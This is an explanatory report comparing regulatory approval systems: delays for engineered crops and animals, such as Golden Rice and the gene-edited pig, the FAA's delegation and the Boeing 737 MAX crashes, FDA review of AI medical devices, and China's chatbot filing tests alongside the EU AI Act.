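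The case of an engineered mosquito shows more clearly how an agency can cause delay. In 2010 its developer applied to USDA to run field trials of the mosquitoes, whose offspring die young, which reduces the wild population. According to NSCEB staff, USDA passed the case to the FDA in 2011, the FDA worked on an environmental assessment until 2016, and the developer then had to apply for trials again at the EPA. After 15 years the mosquito still had no American approval, while Brazil had approved it in nine years.

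### Golden Rice

Supporters of genetic engineering often cite Golden Rice as proof that regulation kills people. Two university scientists, Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer, announced the rice in 2000. They had added genes that make the grain produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Many children in poor countries go blind or die because they get too little of the vitamin. No country let farmers grow the rice until 2021, 21 years after the announcement.

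Developers spent much of that time making a rice that worked. The first plants contained at most 1.6 micrograms of beta-carotene per gram, too little to be of much use. In 2005, Syngenta scientists raised this to as much as 37 micrograms by replacing one of the genes. The International Rice Research Institute (IRRI), a non-profit based in the Philippines, then bred the trait into local varieties. In trials in 2012 and 2013, its rice yielded less than the varieties farmers already grew, so IRRI switched to plants that had the new DNA at a different place in the genome.

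Opponents also caused delays. Protesters tore up a Golden Rice trial plot in August 2013. In December 2015 the Philippine Supreme Court struck down the country's biosafety rules in a case about an engineered aubergine, and the government had to write new ones. Golden Rice's developers applied for approval in 2017. The Philippines approved the rice as food in December 2019 and for cultivation in July 2021. The official review took about four years, a fifth of the total.

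In a 2010 article in *Nature*, Potrykus blamed regulation for most of the delay. He has a point, because regulation also causes delays that the four years don't include. Regulators review each insertion of DNA separately, so a developer has to choose one early and build the whole dossier around it. If the choice turns out badly, as IRRI's did, much of the work has to be redone. Conventional breeders can keep many candidates in the field and drop the poor ones. But the anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone pointed out in 2016 that nobody had yet asked the Philippine authorities to approve the rice for sale, so they could hardly have been delaying it.

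This dispute affects the best-known estimate of the harm caused by the delay. The economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman calculated in 2014 that India had lost about 1.4 million years of healthy life in a decade without Golden Rice. They assumed the rice was available from the early 2000s, before anyone had a variety with enough beta-carotene, let alone one that also yielded well. The delay did real harm, but regulation was only one of its causes.

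Filipino farmers had grown Golden Rice for only a short time when the country's Court of Appeals revoked its permit in April 2024. Greenpeace and a farmers' network had brought the case, and the judges applied the precautionary principle, citing a lack of scientific certainty about the rice's safety. The order stopped commercial planting, and the rice's public developers asked the court to reconsider. When the court ruled, Bangladesh had still not decided on an application it received in 2017. An approval is worth less to a developer if courts can revoke it after three years, because even a non-profit developer has to persuade farmers and seed growers to invest in the crop.

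### Faster cases

More recent animals have reached approval faster. In December 2015 American researchers reported that they had made pigs resistant to porcine reproductive and respiratory syndrome (PRRS) by disabling a gene that the virus needs to infect pig cells. The disease kills piglets and costs American pork producers about $1.2 billion a year. The FDA approved a gene-edited pig from the British breeding company Genus in April 2025, less than ten years after the report, while the salmon had taken 26 years from the first fish to approval.

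The pig had several advantages. The FDA had written down its procedure by then, and the edit removed a piece of the pig's own DNA without adding any from another species. Pigs in barns are also less likely than fish to mix with wild relatives, and Genus is a large company with customers who want the product. One comparison isn't enough to tell how much of the time saved was due to the agency.

Genus said that before selling the approved pig, it would seek approval in the main markets for American pork, including Mexico, Canada and Japan. It had the same reason to wait as Dow had with its maize.

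Some products now avoid full review. In 2022 the FDA decided that two beef cattle, gene-edited to have short, cooling coats, posed so little risk that their developer did not need approval. Many gene-edited plants fall outside USDA's rules. According to the Breakthrough Institute, the department has more than halved the time it takes to confirm this since it returned to its older procedures.

### Who can afford to wait

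Public researchers developed one of the first successful engineered crops, a papaya that resists a virus then destroying Hawaii's orchards. The first application for a field trial was made in 1991, and the papaya received full approval in 1997. Few publicly developed crops have followed it. According to Lubieniechi and colleagues, Canada has approved 147 plants with new traits since 1995, of which multinational companies developed 89%, small and medium-sized firms developed 10%, and public breeders developed only one plant. In Argentina, foreign multinationals hold 90% of approvals.

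Fixed costs are an obvious explanation, because safety tests cost about the same whether farmers plant a crop on a thousand hectares or ten million. Phillips and Williams suppose that a developer clears $10 for each hectare planted in a year. At that rate, the developer would need 4.3 million hectares to recover the $43.2 million in the 2022 survey. Phillips and Williams count at least 40 maize-growing countries where a company would probably not recover even the lowest likely cost of seeking approval, $500,000, within ten years. Nobody has applied in many small markets, and Phillips and Williams add that regulators have explicitly rejected few if any engineered crops on safety grounds.

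Discovery and development are also a fixed cost, and companies in the 2022 survey spent much more on them ($71.8 million) than on regulation. A developer also needs licences for other firms' patents, access to high-yielding varieties and a way to sell seed, all of which favour large companies. Mergers have reduced the number of large companies as well. Canada's figures count against the view that large companies dominate because regulation has the wrong trigger. Lubieniechi and colleagues praise Canada for reviewing plants by their traits instead of how breeders made them, yet multinationals dominate there as much as in Argentina.

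Public developers have also succeeded where they needed only one market, bringing an insect-resistant aubergine to farmers in Bangladesh and an insect-resistant cowpea to farmers in Nigeria. *Cost of Developing a GM Crop Demystified*, from ISAAA, a non-profit that promotes agricultural biotechnology, describes a study of potatoes resistant to late blight. The study concluded that public institutions in developing countries can still make a significant contribution.

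The most direct evidence that review costs matter comes from the four years of USDA's SECURE rule, when a first review needed no field data, which made applying cheaper. The Breakthrough Institute found that large companies made up a smaller share of the applicants with transgenic plants in those years than under the petition system. Some of the small developers might have applied anyway, since laboratory work was also becoming cheaper. Passing USDA's review also did not bring their plants to market.

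## Aircraft certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

Drug and seed companies run the tests on their products, and government staff judge the results. Aircraft makers also run their own tests, but in the United States their employees make many of the judgements too, on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). This arrangement, called delegation, was in place through decades of improving safety, and also when the FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed within five months of each other because of a flaw in their flight-control software.

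### From a design to a certificate

An airliner needs several approvals. A type certificate covers the design and a production certificate covers the factory. Each finished aircraft then needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly.

When a manufacturer applies for a type certificate, it and the FAA first settle which safety rules apply. If the design has a feature that the rules do not cover, the FAA can add special conditions. The two sides then agree on the means of compliance, which is how the manufacturer will show that the design meets each rule (by calculation, laboratory test, simulator or test flight). The manufacturer writes this into certification plans, carries out the calculations and tests, and reports the results. Someone with the FAA's authority must then find that the design complies with each rule.

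The standard for a system such as the flight controls depends on how bad a failure would be. As a rough guide, a "major" failure may happen at most once in 100,000 flight hours, a "hazardous" one once in 10 million and a "catastrophic" one once in a billion. No single fault may cause a catastrophic failure. The manufacturer proposes the category, so if it overestimates how well pilots will cope with a failure, the system only has to meet a lower standard.

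A manufacturer that modifies an approved aircraft can apply for an amended type certificate. Under the FAA's Changed Product Rule, it must show compliance only for the parts it changes and the parts those changes affect. These parts normally have to meet the latest rules, with exceptions such as when a newer rule would be impractical to meet. The rest of the aircraft keeps its existing approval.

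The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967, and the MAX was the twelfth model derived from it. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes one of the exceptions the FAA made for the MAX. Since 1982, new airliners have commonly had a central alerting system that helps pilots decide which of several warnings to deal with first. The FAA let Boeing leave this system out of the MAX because Boeing argued that adding it would be impractical and expensive.

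### Why the FAA delegates

The FAA has too few people to check every calculation in a new airliner. In 2019 its acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate that doing all the work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion. The manufacturer's engineers also know the design best, and they can approve routine items without waiting for a government office. Congress has favoured delegation for these reasons. Negroni's *Investigation Shows Early Deception by Boeing on 737 Max* reports that Congress passed a law to extend delegation shortly before the first MAX crash, against the FAA's wishes.

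The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) notes that most aviation authorities delegate certification work. The review, by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities, found that about 1,500 people at Boeing worked in the unit that acted for the FAA. The FAA office overseeing them had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, for all of Boeing's airliners.

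Boeing paid and managed the people who were supposed to represent the FAA. In a 2016 company survey of these employees, 39% of those who replied perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

### How MCAS became dangerous

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, and they tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down without any command from the pilots.

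The first version of MCAS activated only in extreme high-speed manoeuvres and could move the stabiliser by 0.6 degrees at a time. Test flights then showed that the MAX also handled badly when close to stalling at low speed. In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, where it could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees. It could also activate again after the pilots had corrected the movement.

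MCAS read the aircraft's angle to the airflow from one sensor, although the MAX had two. If that sensor wrongly showed a steep angle, MCAS would push down the nose of an aircraft that was flying normally. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds, so it did not rate this failure as catastrophic, and the ban on single faults did not apply. In a 2016 analysis, Boeing itself found that a response that took more than ten seconds could be catastrophic.

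MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees a second, or about 1.1 degrees in four seconds and the full 2.5 degrees in just over nine. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the test of how the MAX handled with its stabiliser out of position had covered only 0.6 degrees, based on three seconds of movement at a slower rate.

The review could not establish where the FAA's guidance on reaction times came from. The guidance's three-second assumption dated back decades, to when pilots watched the autopilot constantly. Test pilots also know which fault is coming, unlike airline pilots. A NASA study had found that airline pilots took much longer to react than the guidance assumed, even when they expected the event.

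To calculate the odds of a hazardous failure, Boeing multiplied the chance that MCAS would fail by one in 1,000, the assumed chance that the aircraft would be in an unusual flight condition at the time. With that factor, a failure rate of one in 10,000 was enough to meet the one-in-10-million limit for hazardous failures. According to the review, this was not a standard way to show compliance.

### What the FAA knew

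In 2013 Boeing employees discussed how to describe MCAS to outsiders. According to the minutes, if they presented it as a new function, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". They decided to call it an addition to "speed trim", an older system, and a Boeing employee who acted for the FAA agreed.

Training mattered commercially because airlines wanted pilots of older 737s to fly the MAX without simulator sessions. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed such sessions.

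The table draws on the House committee's report and on *Inspector General report details how Boeing played down MCAS*, The Columbian's account of a government timeline.

| Date | What happened at Boeing | What the FAA knew |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator takes more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation | That MCAS exists, but apparently not the test result |
| 2015–2016 | An employee who acts for the FAA questions the reliance on one sensor and the repeated activations | Nothing of these concerns |
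| March 2016 | Managers approve the stronger MCAS, and hours later Boeing asks to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual | The official who agrees does not know about the change |
| Mid-2016 | Test flights include the stronger version | The FAA's test pilots know, but the engineer reviewing the safety assessment does not |
| January 2019 | Boeing explains MCAS in detail after the first crash | Several FAA engineers see the full picture for the first time |

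The FAA delegated more of the MAX's certification work to Boeing over time. In late 2013 it had delegated 28 of 87 certification plans, and three years later it had delegated 79 of 91. It had delegated all 91 by March 2017, when it certified the plane.

Boeing told the House committee that it had not hidden MCAS and had repeatedly described it to regulators as new. This is partly true, since briefings mentioned MCAS by name from the start, but the safety documents did not make clear how strong it was or which sensor it used. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A jury acquitted one of them, Mark Forkner, the following year.

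### Two crashes

In October 2018, a mechanic fitted a faulty refurbished sensor to a MAX belonging to the Indonesian airline Lion Air. MCAS activated on the next flight, but an off-duty pilot in the cockpit worked out what was happening and told the crew to cut power to the stabiliser. The captain did not mention this step in the maintenance log. The next day, October 29, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

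The FAA issued an emergency order that reminded pilots how to stop unwanted stabiliser movement but did not mention MCAS. In December its analysts estimated that the MAX would have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nothing changed. The agency let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On March 10, 2019, a sensor failed on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX just after take-off, and MCAS activated four times. The aircraft crashed within six minutes, killing all 157 people on board and bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346.

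China, the EU and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did so on March 13. The American grounding lasted 20 months, and Boeing estimated its own costs at more than $20 billion. The FAA required Boeing to fix several faults, including MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, its repeated activations and the strength of its commands (FAA, 2022). The new software compares readings from both sensors and activates only once per event, and pilots now train for MCAS failures in a simulator.

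Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee reported that even after the crashes, while the FAA was reviewing the repaired aircraft, Boeing improperly influenced the agency's simulator tests of pilot reaction times.

### A small change and a dependent reviewer

The inquiries found that the established procedure had allowed most of this. *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, a 2021 audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general, concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the certification process. The Joint Authorities Technical Review also found that they had followed the Changed Product Rule, though it questioned whether the MAX met some other requirements.

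The 2016 change was small in engineering terms. It used an existing computer and motor, and mainly altered when and how far the stabiliser moved. But it allowed one bad sensor to set off a series of dives while several other warnings distracted the pilots. Boeing had spread its analysis over several documents and reused parts from the previous 737, so nobody had assessed the whole combination. An approval process limited to what has changed can miss this kind of risk, and a similar problem arises when manufacturers update AI software in approved medical devices.

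The review's members recommended assessing every change for its effect on the whole aircraft and its crew. That would catch more interactions between systems, but an amended certificate would then save less time and money.

The FAA also relied on manufacturers to identify significant changes, and Boeing did not identify MCAS as one, according to *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021). The FAA therefore paid MCAS little attention and later delegated the review of the system's safety assessment. Private auditors of AI developers could likewise depend on their clients to identify significant changes.

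The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. This is plausible but hard to prove, because FAA engineers studied MCAS closely only after a crash had drawn their attention to it. More staff would not have been enough if they had received the same incomplete documents. Better communication inside the FAA might have helped, since its own test pilots knew about the stronger version of MCAS.

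### Reform and delegation since 2020

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave before it delegates the safety assessment of a critical system. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical systems and later changes to them. The FAA approves the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf, and the law forbids managers from interfering with their work.

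These rules leave delegation in place, and in 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's authority for three years. In 2024, an expert panel required by the law reported that Boeing's reorganisation of the unit had made interference less likely but that employees could still face retaliation. The inspector general still lists an update of the Changed Product Rule as unfinished. The FAA said in 2021 that many of the audit's recommendations would take almost five years to implement because it needed to coordinate with foreign authorities.

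The law also barred the FAA from certifying airliners without a modern alerting system after December 2022. Boeing missed that deadline for the last two versions of the MAX, and Congress exempted them on condition that the whole MAX fleet got other safety improvements. The FAA certified one of the two, the MAX 10, in October 2026, and the deadlines for those improvements run from that date, as Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*. The MAX 10 had first flown more than five years earlier, whereas the first MAX took about 13 months to go from first flight to certification. Closer scrutiny was one reason for the longer wait. Another was that Boeing had to fix a fault in the engine anti-ice system.

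Boeing lost and regained a different power, the right to issue airworthiness certificates for finished aircraft. The FAA took over this task for the MAX in 2019 and for the larger 787 in 2022. From September 2025, the FAA and Boeing issued the certificates in alternating weeks, and their inspectors reached similar findings. In July 2026, the FAA gave the task back to Boeing for both models, according to *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026). FAA officials say their inspectors can now spend more time looking for defects earlier in production.

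An accident in January 2024 supports that reasoning. A panel blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because Boeing had left out the bolts meant to hold it in place. The FAA, not Boeing, was then issuing the certificates for new MAX aircraft, but an inspector making final checks could not have seen that bolts behind the cabin wall were missing. The agency then capped MAX production at 38 a month and had raised the limit to 47 by summer 2026.

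### The long-run safety record

Commercial flying became extremely safe while regulators relied on delegation. In the five years before the Joint Authorities Technical Review reported, airliners worldwide averaged one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. In the United States, only one airline passenger had died in an accident in more than ten years. That run ended in January 2025, when an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people, but the airliner's design did not cause the collision.

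The 737 MAX had made roughly half a million flights before it was grounded, and its rate of fatal crashes was about ten times the world average.

The record is strong evidence that a regulator can delegate most of its checks and still oversee a very safe industry. It is weaker evidence of how much design approval contributes, because pilot training, maintenance, air traffic control and accident investigation also improved. It also cannot show whether less delegation would have made flying even safer, since most aviation authorities delegate too.

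## Medical devices that contain AI

Some AI products already need government permission before they can be sold. American law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, so a program that looks for tumours in scans comes under the FDA's device rules. In September 2026 the agency's public list of authorised devices that use AI had 1,614 entries, according to IntuitionLabs, a consultancy. About three quarters are for radiology. The true number is probably higher, because the FDA compiles the list by searching for AI terms in the public summaries of its decisions.

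### Three routes to market

A device's route depends on how risky it is and whether something similar is already on sale.

| Route | Which devices | What the company must show | FDA's target for a decision | Share of AI devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Mostly moderate risk, with a similar device on the market | The device is as safe and effective as the similar one | 90 days | 97.1% |
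| De Novo classification | Low or moderate risk, with no similar device | Benefits outweigh risks, given suitable controls | 150 days | 2.4% |
| Premarket approval | High risk | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, usually from clinical trials | 180 days, or 320 with an advisory committee | 0.2% |

The shares come from *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025), which covers the 903 devices on the FDA's list up to August 2024. The pattern has held since then. Of the 86 AI devices that the FDA authorised in the second quarter of 2026, 84 used the 510(k) route and two used De Novo, according to Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026). The targets leave out the time companies spend answering the FDA's questions. With that time included, clearing an AI device usually takes four to five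 months.

Of the three pathways, premarket approval is the most similar to drug approval, and only two of the 903 devices went through it. One was PAPNET, which the FDA approved in 1995. It used neural networks, an early form of today's AI, to pick out suspicious cells on cervical smears that laboratory staff had judged normal.

The De Novo route suits devices with no earlier equivalent, such as IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, which the FDA authorised in 2018. The device uses photographs of the retina to determine, without a doctor, whether a person with diabetes should see an eye specialist. Its maker tested it on 900 patients at ten primary care clinics, where it correctly identified about 87% of those with diabetic eye disease and 90% of those without. A De Novo decision also creates a category that later products can join through a 510(k), as a rival, EyeArt, did in 2020.

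UpDoc, a phone app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin, went through the FDA's 510(k) process. A doctor sets the treatment plan, and patients report their blood sugar by typing or talking to the app. The company argued that UpDoc was "substantially equivalent" to d-Nav, an older insulin calculator with the same purpose, and the FDA agreed after 85 days. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists clinical studies as "not applicable". The company submitted usability tests and software documentation instead. The app's legal category is "predictive pulmonary-function value calculator", which is named for devices that predict lung function.

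Showing that a device is similar to an older one is a much weaker requirement than proving that it helps patients. The older device may have been cleared because it resembled a still older one, so a gap in the evidence can carry over from one device to the next. Windecker and colleagues point out that a company may even use a device for comparison that its maker has voluntarily recalled.

### Changing the software after clearance

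Companies keep changing their software after the FDA has cleared it. Even an unchanged AI model can become less accurate when a hospital buys a new scanner or starts to see different patients. Retraining the model on newer data may fix this, but it also alters weights throughout the model, so the new version may improve at one hospital and get worse at another. Requiring a new application for each retraining would lead companies to put off useful updates, but without any new applications, the FDA's original review would soon provide little information about the version in use.

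A predetermined change control plan lets a company make planned changes to a device without applying to the FDA again. The company describes the changes in its original application, and the FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The first plans date from 2020, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), and Congress wrote them into law in December 2022. The FDA finalised its guidance on plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025 as *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

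In a plan, the company lists the specific changes it expects to make, explains how it will develop and test each one, and assesses how the changes could affect patients, individually and together.

Suppose a company sells software that flags a possible collapsed lung on chest X-rays. It trained the model at four large hospitals, and customers elsewhere report more missed cases. Its plan might look like this:

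1. **Changes.** The company will retrain the model up to twice a year on X-rays from new hospitals. The software will still look for the same condition in adults, using the same type of image.
2. **Tests.** Three radiologists will label the new images. The company will then run the model on X-rays from hospitals that supplied no training data, including 300 that show a collapsed lung. The 95% confidence interval for the detection rate must lie entirely above 85%. The plan also limits false alarms and any decline at the original four hospitals.
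3. **Effects.** The model should miss fewer cases at new hospitals. It might instead learn some quirk of one hospital's scanner, or get worse where it used to work well. The separate test images and the check on the original hospitals are there to catch both problems.

If the retrained model finds 270 of the 300 cases, or 90%, the interval starts at about 86% and the model passes. If it finds 264, or 88%, the interval starts at about 84% and the company has to keep the old version. A model that found 90% of only 60 cases would also fail, because the interval would start at about 80%. After a pass, the company updates the instructions, tells its customers and releases the new version. The company would have to go back to the FDA for the model to read children's X-rays or look for pneumonia.

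UpDoc's plan covers six kinds of change, including new languages, new insulin products and a different maximum dose. Each change must pass every automated software test, and none may alter the fixed logic that calculates doses. Under the FDA's clearance letter (FDA, 2025), the company needs a new clearance if it departs from the plan in a way that could significantly affect safety.

Under such a plan, the company assesses its own test results after each update, much as Boeing's employees made findings for the FAA. But the FDA has agreed to the passing criteria in advance, which leaves less to the company's judgement. The law also stops small changes from accumulating across products, because a competitor can claim similarity only to the version the FDA reviewed, not to one changed later under the plan.

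These plans are still uncommon. Innolitics found that 12 of the 86 authorisations from the second quarter of 2026 mentioned a plan. In the same quarter, the FDA cleared 12 applications of a shorter type for changes to a company's own device. Some of those changes added patient groups or altered the model's output.

### How much testing, and how many recalls

Windecker and colleagues found a reported clinical study for 505 of the 903 devices. The public documents stated that no study had been done for 218 devices and did not include this information for the other 180. A "clinical study" here can consist of just running the software on stored scans. Of the 505 studies, 193 used existing records, 41 followed patients forward in time and 12 were randomised. The summaries did not specify a design for the other 259.

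Even a randomised study may measure accuracy without measuring whether patients live longer or feel better. Few cleared devices have been tested on such outcomes, according to the article *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. This is less alarming for products such as software that measures the size of a heart chamber, because stored scans are an inexpensive and sensible way to check whether the measurement is correct. However, stored scans cannot show how a busy doctor uses the measurement.

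Two studies compared this evidence with later recalls. A recall does not always remove a device from use, and often the company just corrects the software. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used the same 903 devices.

| Clinical study before authorisation | Devices | Later recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
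| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Not stated | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024 and found 182 recall events affecting 60 of them. Devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for company type, medical specialty and clearance period.

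The threefold difference in the table probably overstates what testing achieves. Companies recalled 12.1% of the devices that combined software with hardware but only 2.1% of those that were software alone, and hardware can fail for reasons unrelated to AI. Using a model that adjusts for this and other differences, Ren and colleagues estimated that a typical radiology device with hardware and no reported safety problems had a one-year recall risk of 3.7% with a clinical study and 4.9% without one. The uncertainty ranges, roughly 1 to 13% and 2 to 17%, mostly overlap. Careful companies may also test more and make better devices, so neither study can show that testing prevents recalls.

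Recalls are an imperfect measure of harm. Lee and colleagues found that publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. They suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. Another possibility is that large companies have more customers, who notice more faults. If a model misses tumours at a few small clinics and nobody notices, there may never be a recall.

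About 43% of recall events for AI devices came within a year of clearance, roughly double the proportion for 510(k) devices in general. Many of these faults could therefore have been found early. Lee and colleagues propose either requiring tests on new patients before clearance or granting clearances that expire unless the company supplies confirming data. An expiry date would give companies a reason to finish follow-up studies promptly, which accelerated drug approval often fails to do.

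### Products built on language models

A large language model is an AI model that reads and writes text, like those behind popular chatbots. UpDoc's maker describes the app as the first authorised software device in which patients interact directly with such a model, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2026). One part of the software holds the conversation, and another calculates the dose from rules the doctor has set, so the FDA in effect cleared an insulin calculator that patients can talk to. The term "language model" does not appear in the FDA's decision summary, so a list based on AI terms in such summaries could easily omit the app.

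A device is much easier to review if its language model plays no part in medical decisions, but this restriction gives up much of what these models can do. In August 2026 the FDA asked for advice on products whose models do play a part in those decisions. Its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, is not guidance and leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. The paper sorts software by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do.

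*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes an approach the FDA is considering, modelled on how doctors qualify. A product would first undergo standard tests of medical knowledge and safe behaviour. Its maker would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, for example by running the software alongside doctors without letting it affect care. The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz, who advises device companies, says the agency has suggested this trade before but has been reluctant to make it.

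Most such products will rely on a general model from another company. The FDA would still expect the device maker to evaluate the finished product, and it would not review the general model separately. The model's developer could volunteer information in a file for device makers to cite. Covington notes that the FDA wants to know how device makers would detect and respond to updates of the underlying model. This is a harder version of the retraining problem, because the device maker may not control the updates that its change control plan has to cover.

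The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. Formal policy could take years. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance followed several years later.

### What the FDA leaves alone

A 2016 law exempts some software that advises health professionals. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images, and the professional must be able to independently check the basis for its advice. The FDA has held that software does not qualify if it offers a single recommendation instead of a list of options. In guidance from January 2026, it kept that reading of the law but said it would not enforce the rules where only one option is "clinically appropriate". The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) points out that the FDA did not define this phrase.

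The change matters for language models because they are best at drafting text. According to Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, software may now turn a radiologist's findings into a draft report with a suggested diagnosis, provided a professional reviews and finalises it. A second guidance document eased oversight of some wellness products that measure blood sugar, blood pressure or blood oxygen. The FDA issued both documents without asking for public comment. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls this unusual for changes of this size.

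A pilot scheme called TEMPO lets selected companies offer a device for a use the FDA has not yet authorised. The device must not pose a potentially serious risk, and the company must collect data on how patients fare. The FDA expects the company to apply for authorisation later, according to the FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*. The agency plans to take up to about ten companies in each of four areas of care. In July 2026 it chose the first, Dexcom, for a programme that helps people monitor their blood sugar.

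In all these cases except the 2016 exemption, the legal requirement remains, but the FDA chooses not to enforce it. This approach is quicker than changing the law, but a later commissioner could reverse the policy just as quickly.

### One intended use, or none

Device review is manageable because the maker has to state an intended use. For LumineticsCore, the intended use determines which patients to test, what counts as a correct answer and how harmful each kind of mistake is. A missed case may lead to blindness, while a false alarm leads to an unnecessary appointment. Once these were defined, the FDA could answer most of its questions with a study of 900 people.

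A general-purpose model has no statement of intended use. The same model may write software and explain a blood test, and nobody can draw a representative sample of everything its users will ask. The FDA's authority over a model depends on its intended use, which is determined largely by what the maker claims. A company that sells a model as an insulin adviser needs authorisation, but it usually doesn't if it sells the same model as a general assistant and makes no medical claims, even if many customers ask about their insulin.

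Reviewing one use at a time leaves two gaps. First, if twenty device makers build on one model, each tests it for its own purpose, and no one may be responsible for finding a flaw common to all twenty devices. Second, the most serious worries about frontier models concern uses that no developer would put on a label, such as help with a cyberattack. A regulator would have to examine the general model itself to look for those uses, and it is much less clear what standard the model would have to meet.

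## China's filing system and the EU AI Act

China and the European Union both have rules in force for general-purpose models. In China, a company may not open a chatbot to the public until officials have accepted its test results, most of which concern what the chatbot says. In the EU, developers of the largest models must check for dangers such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, but they can release a model without anyone's approval.

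### Filing in China

In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, and six other authorities issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (Library of Congress, *China*, 2023). The measures took effect that August and require a security assessment and a filing for any service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this covers almost any chatbot open to the public.

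The company first tests its own model, then sends the results to the CAC's provincial office along with its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. Officials question the model through test accounts, and the CAC in Beijing makes the final decision. A company that builds an app on a model already on the CAC's list goes through a shorter procedure, called registration, with the provincial office.

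The measures set no deadline for the review. China's general rules on algorithms give officials 30 working days once a filing is complete, but one developer told the Financial Times in 2024 that the whole process had taken months. The company had failed the first time without learning exactly why, and asked its competitors what to change.

China's "filing" system is in practice a form of approval regulation, since officials can refuse a service because of its test results. The system has not stopped Chinese companies from launching chatbots. The CAC had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024 and more than 700 by the end of 2025. But the list includes only services that passed, with no record of how many applicants gave up or how long the others waited, so the harm caused by the delay is unknown.

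### The national standard's tests

The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China set out the tests in *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard that took effect in November 2025. Baidu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and other developers helped draft it. The standard is formally voluntary, but it exists to support filing, so a company that ignores it risks having its filing refused.

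The standard lists 31 types of risk in five groups. For each type, the company must write at least a set number of questions that might provoke a bad answer.

| Group | Types | Examples | Minimum questions per type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, promotion of terrorism, pornography, harmful falsehoods | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender or age | 50 |
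| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, disclosure of trade secrets | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, loss of privacy, harm to health | 20 |
| Failures in sensitive services, such as medicine and finance | 2 | Gross inaccuracy, answers that do not help | 20 |

The whole bank must contain at least 2,000 questions, and the company must update it every month. The company also needs two smaller banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should answer. Testers then draw samples from the banks and from the training data.

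| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Answers free of all 31 risks | 1,000 questions judged by people and 1,000 judged by software | At least 90% in each |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | At most 5% refused |
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items for each type of data, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
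| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |

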